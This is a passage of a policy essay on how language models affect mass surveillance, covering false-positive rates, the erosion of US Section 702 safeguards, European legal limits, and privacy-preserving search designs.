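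High confidence does not reliably distinguish correct answers from mistakes that models share, either. In a small test of 46 questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic models tended to be confident in the wrong answers they shared.

Targets also adapt to what a system looks for. Taipale argued that this can help investigators, because avoiding surveillance leaves traces too. During the conflict with the IRA, British forces often watched the side roads near their roadblocks for drivers trying to avoid the checks. But many innocent people use encrypted apps or change phones, so apparent attempts to avoid digital surveillance are usually weak evidence of wrongdoing. Jensen and colleagues warned that terrorists could also use false identities, or contact unrelated people to hide their real connections.

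An agency may not notice that its targets have adapted. If terrorists learn to avoid the original 99% test and recall falls to 33%, the test still flags about a million innocent people. Precision falls by two thirds, but the only change the agency sees is that its list of about a million names is 660 names shorter.

### Fewer errors per person, more people accused

A model with a low error rate can still wrongly flag more people than the cruder method it replaces, because it can check so many more. Suppose detectives investigate 10,000 innocent people a year and wrongly conclude that 5% of them, or 500 people, are suspects. If a model with a false positive rate of 0.1% replaces the detectives and checks 10 million innocent people a year, it wrongly flags 10,000 of them, which is 20 times as many even though its error rate is 50 times lower.

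London is a small-scale example. Its police cameras wrongly flagged ten people in the year to September 2025 and 17 in a little over nine months of 2026, although more than 99% of the 2026 alerts were correct. At the 2026 rate per face scanned, a network that scanned a billion faces a year would wrongly flag about 3,700.

Cheap checks also encourage governments to look for more kinds of people. The improved test for terrorists, with a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, wrongly flagged about 1,000 of 100 million adults. If a government used tests with the same false positive rate to look for a thousand kinds of people, from smugglers to benefit fraudsters to people planning an illegal strike, the tests could produce a million false flags. The original, much cruder test produced that many when it looked only for terrorists.

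Better AI reduces false accusations if an agency keeps the same list of people to investigate and uses the model to remove names before anyone acts. But the agency may use the time it saves to pursue weaker leads. A detective could not spend hours on everyone with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a terrorist. With a model, the agency can investigate them all for a few dollars each. For every 1,000 people it investigates, it may find a terrorist whom the police would have missed, but it will also search the private lives of 999 others whom the police would have left alone.

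## Which safeguards still work when a model does the reading

The legal safeguards on surveillance date from a time when agencies could not read most of what they collected. In Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, Faiza Patel argues that language models undermine the American rules on keeping, searching and masking data. Patel works at the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute that campaigns for tighter surveillance law. Her argument is mostly about what models could do, because the government has disclosed almost nothing about how it uses them on intercepted communications.

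### Limits on collecting and keeping data

Limits on collection work best, since no model can read a message that an agency never obtained. But some of them work partly because analysts are scarce. Under Section 702, analysts choose each foreign target, so the number of targets is limited by the time analysts have. That number rose by 20% in 2025, according to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. There is no public evidence that AI caused the increase. But a model that proposed targets could raise the number much further, and agencies would also collect messages from Americans who write to the new targets. The public might not notice the growth in Americans' messages, because the NSA has refused to estimate how many Americans' communications it collects.

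Executive Order 12333, a presidential order on intelligence gathering, lets agencies collect in bulk abroad without naming a target, and no court supervises them. Under its SOMALGET program, the NSA recorded nearly every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days. No agency had enough staff to listen to a whole country's calls, but software can now transcribe them all and a model can read the transcripts.

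Agencies normally have to delete Americans' communications after five years, unless a senior official states in writing that they serve a foreign intelligence need. In practice, this rule relied on the time it took to write reasons, so that most data would expire before anyone looked at it. A model can write a plausible reason for keeping each message. If it wrote 10,000 reasons a day and the official spent one minute on each, the official would need 21 working days to review one day's output. Patel also expects analysts to choose to keep more data, in case a model later finds a connection they cannot see.

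A fixed limit on the number of extensions would still work because it does not depend on how much effort each extension takes. Models that can read everything could also find an American's messages to a grandmother abroad and delete them within days instead of years. Agencies may resist deleting the messages in case they matter later.

### Searches without a name

When FBI employees search Section 702 data for an American, they have to record the search term and their reason, and get approval. These rules depend on someone typing a name, an email address or another identifier. A model searches by meaning. In Patel's example, an analyst asks who is organizing a protest, and the model finds a person whose messages never use the word "protest". The analyst never entered that person's name, so the search doesn't trigger the rules.

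The FBI has already had trouble applying search safeguards to a tool much simpler than an AI model. In August 2024 the Justice Department learned of an "advanced filter function" that let agents open a foreign target's communications, choose a person from a list of those in contact with the target, and read that person's messages. According to Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, the FBI did not count these as searches, so agents probably did not get the required approvals or record their reasons. The FBI disabled the tool in early 2025. The department could not determine whether the searches had been proper because it had no access to the historical data.

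*FISA Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), the agencies' fact sheet, reports that the FBI counted 7,413 searches for Americans in 2025, down from 119,383 in 2022. ODNI credits technical controls, new policies and more cautious staff for the drop, and these probably did prevent many careless searches. The fact sheet also reports that 98.9% of the searches reviewed complied with the rules. But that rate covers only searches that the FBI had identified as searches for Americans, which leaves out everything agents did with the filter. An agency that switched from typing searches to asking a model questions could report fewer searches every year while reading more Americans' messages.

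One remedy is to apply the rules to results instead of search terms. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court moved in this direction in March 2026 when it found that narrowing a foreign target's communications to those with one American counts as a search for that American, according to a New York Times report summarized in Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026). The same reasoning would require approval whenever a model's answer names or quotes an American, whatever the analyst had asked.

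Even this safeguard would fail if the model's own findings could justify the approval. An agency could have the model read everyone's messages and then show a judge the most suspicious passages. The judge would see a strong case without knowing how many innocent people's messages the model had read to find it. To prevent this, the law would have to control what the model may read before anyone approves a search, as well as what it may show.

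### Masked names

Agencies usually replace an American's name in an intelligence report with a label such as "USP1". A reader who needs the name must ask the agency that wrote the report, which records the request and its decision. The label protects the person only if the rest of the report does not identify them. A model that can identify a forum user from a job, a city and a hobby may be able to identify USP1 from similar details, and an analyst who used it that way would not have to file a request.

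The NSA revealed 24,487 Americans' identities on request in 2025, almost twice as many as in 2024. ODNI attributes the increase to a single report on foreign hackers' attempts to break into critical infrastructure. That is a legitimate reason, and many of those identified may have been victims. But the figure only counts identities revealed through formal requests, so it would not rise if analysts began getting names from models.

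Agencies could use the same models to test their masks. Before distributing a report, an agency could use a model to try to identify USP1, and remove details until the attempt fails. The test would be easy to run, but each detail removed would make the report less informative, and the person would be protected only against models not much more capable than the one used in the test.

### Human reviewers and outside auditors

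Experiments on facial recognition and other tasks have found that people often defer to the machine rather than form the independent judgment that human review relies on. To make checking easier, US intelligence standards require analysts to document the source of each claim. Patel doubts that language models can meet this requirement, because their answers draw on patterns in an enormous body of training text.

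That is too pessimistic about a model that searches an agency's own files, since it can quote a message and point the reviewer to the original. The harder problem is that the reviewer doesn't see the ordinary messages the model leaves out. Agencies could give the reviewer a random sample of those too, or have a second analyst look for innocent explanations.

Outside auditors do not need to read as fast as the model, because a random sample of its work can reveal how often it breaks the rules. But they need complete records and protection from the people they audit. American oversight became weaker in early 2025, when President Trump dismissed the Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which had checked the NSA's twelve success stories against classified files. This left one member, Beth Williams, doing limited work without a quorum, according to Privacy Daily's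 *Fired Democratic PCLOB Member Considering Legal Action* (2025).

Two of the dismissed members sued. A district court ruled in May 2025 that their removal was unlawful, but the D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended that ruling during the appeal. The appeals court then waited for the Supreme Court, which ruled in June 2026 that Congress cannot protect the heads of most independent agencies from dismissal without cause, as the privacy group EPIC (2026) reported. The Supreme Court's ruling makes the two members' case much harder to win. In mid-November, *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) still urged the appeals court to side with them.

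### Section 702 after it lapsed

Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026, after Democrats withdrew support over Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a housing official, to oversee the intelligence agencies. Collection has continued because, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), existing court authorizations remain valid until their own expiry dates, and companies must keep obeying orders issued under them. The surveillance court approved the latest one-year authorization on March 17, 2026, so collection can continue until March 17, 2027.

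If Congress does nothing, the government will then generally need a separate court order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Many Section 702 targets would not meet that standard, and the court could hardly process 350,000 applications. Two senior Republican senators have asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. The resulting program could lack the court supervision that Section 702 now has.

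Supporters of renewing FISA Section 702 hope to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill before Democrats take control of both chambers in January. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wants to act now because he expects "a very different 702" next year, according to Baratta (2026), *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*. Senator Ron Wyden and more than 25 civil society groups oppose this plan. Congress had not settled the matter by November 18, according to the latest update in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), which was published on December 4.

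They also disagree about whether the government should need a warrant to search the data for an American. The bill H.R. 8035 would extend the old law unchanged, while S. 3893 would require a warrant. The House rejected a warrant rule by a single vote in 2024. Intelligence officials say warrants would slow urgent investigations and stop analysts from following hunches. The government also says more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702. That is a good reason to keep the program, but not an argument against requiring warrants for some of its searches.

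The claim that warrants would overwhelm the courts has become less convincing. Most proposals would let the FBI first check whether an American had been in contact with a target, and would require a warrant only if there was something to read. Just Security, citing government statistics, says this would eliminate 62% to 98% of applications. Of the 7,413 searches in 2025, about 150 to 2,800 would then have needed a warrant. The number would be higher if it included searches with filters, and much higher if it included every model answer about an American.

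Some FBI employees told the Justice Department's inspector general that heavy oversight had made colleagues reluctant to search the data at all. Missed leads are a real drawback of such oversight, although a judge's approval might reassure agents who now fear punishment for a mistaken search. The warrant proposals would not protect foreigners, because a model could still read all their messages without a judge's approval.

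Congress may have to decide without seeing the most relevant evidence. The government missed a September 13 legal deadline to publish the court's March ruling, and EPIC sued on November 24 to obtain it (Rijo, 2026, *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues*). According to a Brennan Center briefing that cites press reports, the court found similar filtering tools in use at the FBI, the NSA and the CIA.

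### European limits

European courts have put more explicit limits on bulk surveillance. In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk, but ruled that Britain's former system violated the right to privacy. A government minister had approved the warrants instead of an independent body. Applications did not describe the categories of search terms, and analysts did not need prior approval for terms linked to a particular person. (Parliament had already replaced the system in 2016.)

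The court required "end-to-end safeguards", from independent approval at the start to independent review afterward. It reasoned that the intrusion grows from collecting messages to filtering them to having an analyst examine someone's communications. This made sense when filtering was crude, but a model can interpret every message at that stage, so the most serious intrusion may now come early, before the strictest safeguards apply. Requiring prior approval for personal search terms leaves the same gap as the American rule, because a model can find a person without using such terms.

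The EU's Court of Justice considered automated analysis more directly in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a case about airline passenger records. It upheld the EU's screening law but interpreted it narrowly. Authorities may use the records only against terrorism and serious crime with a link to air travel, and a person must review every match. After six months, authorities can keep a passenger's data only if there is objective evidence of a risk.

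The court also barred self-learning systems that can change their criteria, or the weight they give them, without human intervention. It is unclear how far this restricts a language model that has finished training. Such a model does not change while in use, so the wording arguably does not cover it. But the law requires criteria that officials set in advance, and nobody can list the criteria inside a large model. The court also worried that passengers might be unable to challenge a flag because they could not learn why an opaque system had raised it, and that concern applies equally to a model that never changes.

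The AI Act's limits on live facial recognition have applied since February 2, 2025. Police may use it in public places only to find missing people or victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to locate suspects in serious crimes listed in the Act. A national law must allow it, and a court or independent authority must approve each use, within 24 hours in an emergency. London's watch lists would be too broad under these rules, because they include people whom police only want to check are complying with court conditions.

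These limits apply however accurate the cameras are, but they have large gaps. The act exempts systems used exclusively for national security, defense or military purposes, and it has no similar ban on models that read messages. It treats police profiling and face searches in recorded video as high-risk uses, which require documentation, human oversight and other precautions. Those rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027.

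### Searching records without exposing bystanders

Some safeguards can be built into the search software. *Private Algorithms for the Protected in Social Network Search* (Kearns, Roth and colleagues, 2016) describes a search for hidden members of a group, such as a terrorist cell, that limits what its results reveal about everyone else. The program starts from a known target and ranks other people by their closeness to the targets found so far. Investigators check the highest-ranked people, and the program lists only those they confirm as targets.

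Even such a list can expose a bystander. If two targets appear on it and the only possible link between them is a shared doctor, a reader can infer that the doctor knows both. The program therefore adds random noise to its rankings. The guarantee, a version of what computer scientists call differential privacy, compares two networks, G and G′, that differ only in one protected person's contacts. For any possible list L:

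P(L from G) ≤ e^ε · P(L from G′)

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. If ε is 0.1, any list is at most about 10.5% more likely with the person's real contacts than with invented ones. If an outsider thought there was a 1% chance that the doctor knew a particular suspect, seeing the list could raise that estimate to about 1.1% at most.

The added noise makes the search less efficient. Hiding a difference of one contact at ε = 0.1 takes noise that averages about ten contacts, so a target with only two or three links to known suspects can be hard to tell from an innocent person. The privacy loss also grows as the search finds more separate clusters. In tests on two large networks, the method could still find targets. But investigators still examine innocent people during the search, and the government decides who counts as a target.

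*Open, Privacy-Preserving Protocols for Lawful Surveillance* (Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford, 2016) describes a way to follow a chain of phone contacts without giving an agency everyone's numbers. The phone companies keep their own records. Several authorities, for example the FBI, a court and an oversight body, must all approve the starting number and the number of hops. The companies then trace the chain, skipping the contacts of very busy lines such as pizzerias, and return the numbers encrypted so that no single authority can decrypt them.

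Investigators can compare this encrypted list with another one, such as phones that were near two bombings, and the authorities jointly decrypt only the numbers on both lists. Bystanders' numbers stay hidden unless all the authorities collude. In tests, a three-hop search that returned 27,000 encrypted numbers took less than two minutes, and finding matches among 150,000 took less than ten. If the time grows in proportion to the count of numbers, a chain of 1.4 million, the average for the NSA's orders in 2018, would take under two hours.

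No intelligence agency is publicly known to have adopted either design. The computing required does not seem to be the main obstacle, since the US Census Bureau used differential privacy for the 2020 census and Google uses related encrypted matching to warn people about stolen passwords. Both designs restrict agencies to questions they can specify in advance. An analyst could not browse the records, and a language model could not read encrypted messages to look for something suspicious. This restriction gives agencies less flexibility, but it is also why the protection does not weaken as models improve.

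### Duties to measure

For searches that do need readable data, the law could require agencies to measure how well their systems work. London's police already publish the number of faces scanned, alerts and false alerts for each deployment. Intelligence agencies could publish totals without naming anyone or revealing their methods. Even the number of people flagged would help. If a system flagged 100,000 of 100 million adults as possible terrorists, and the population included at most 1,000 terrorists, the public would know that at least 99% of the flags were wrong.

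Measuring what a system misses is harder, but testers can plant invented cases in the data. If the system finds 40 of 50 planted plotters, its recall on such cases is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 66% to 90%. Airport security trainers do something similar when they insert images of weapons into X-ray scans. Real plotters may behave in ways the testers did not imagine, so this estimate is likely to be too high, though it would still be better than none.

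Planted cases can also test the reviewers. An agency could mix invented innocent people into the list of flags and count how many the reviewers approve. If they approve 16 out of 20, their approval is weak evidence that a flag is correct. With this test, the Israeli army could have measured directly whether 20 seconds of review was enough to catch Lavender's mistakes.

Logs also need to record more. A record of search terms was adequate when a person typed each one, but a model may run hundreds of searches to answer one question. The log should include the question, every file the model opened, every person it named, and who received the answer. Auditors could then count how many Americans' messages the model had read, even if its answer mentioned none of those people. Such a log is itself a sensitive database, so it needs its own access rules and deletion date.

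Patel wants Congress to make agencies disclose how their models perform and show that the rules on retention, masking and searches still work. This requirement should be a law rather than an internal policy, because a new administration can discard a policy, as happened with the Biden administration's framework for AI in national security. Publishing error rates would make a bad system much harder to defend, though an agency could still use it.

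### If the system becomes accurate

The common objection that mass surveillance flags too many innocent people weakens as models improve, and some people have been safe mainly because the tools were inaccurate. Suppose a government wants to find 1,000 organizers of an illegal strike among 100 million adults, and its police can investigate 10,000 people a year. The original 99% test would give them a list of about a million names, so they would reach only about ten organizers. With a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, the list would shrink to about 2,000 names, and the police could investigate everyone on it, including 990 organizers.

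Rules about false alarms do not protect those organizers, because the flags against them are correct. They need limits on whom the government may look for, such as the AI Act's list of permitted uses, and on what it can do to the people it finds, such as a judge's ruling that it cannot deport students for their opinions.

Accuracy rules still matter. When targets are as rare as terrorists, even excellent models may flag mostly innocent people, and an agency without ground truth to check the results against may not know it. Limits on what surveillance may be used for have a poor record when an agency enforces them on itself. The surveillance court found "persistent and widespread" FBI violations of the Section 702 search rules, including searches for people arrested during protests and for political donors.

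Governments can also legally expand the permitted uses of data they already have. In 2024 Congress expanded the definition of foreign intelligence to include international drug trafficking, and in April 2025 the surveillance court approved using Section 702 for it. Drug overdoses kill far more Americans than terrorism does, so the change is defensible. But a later Congress could add a purpose that is much harder to defend, and the government would already have the data and the models to search it.

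Limits on what data may be used for are stronger when the government cannot remove them by changing the model's instructions. Deleting data is one such limit. Another is leaving records with phone companies and requiring a court's key to search them. A judge who holds one of the keys can refuse a search for strike organizers, however accurate it would be. That protection depends on the judge being independent, and the members of the oversight board turned out not to be.
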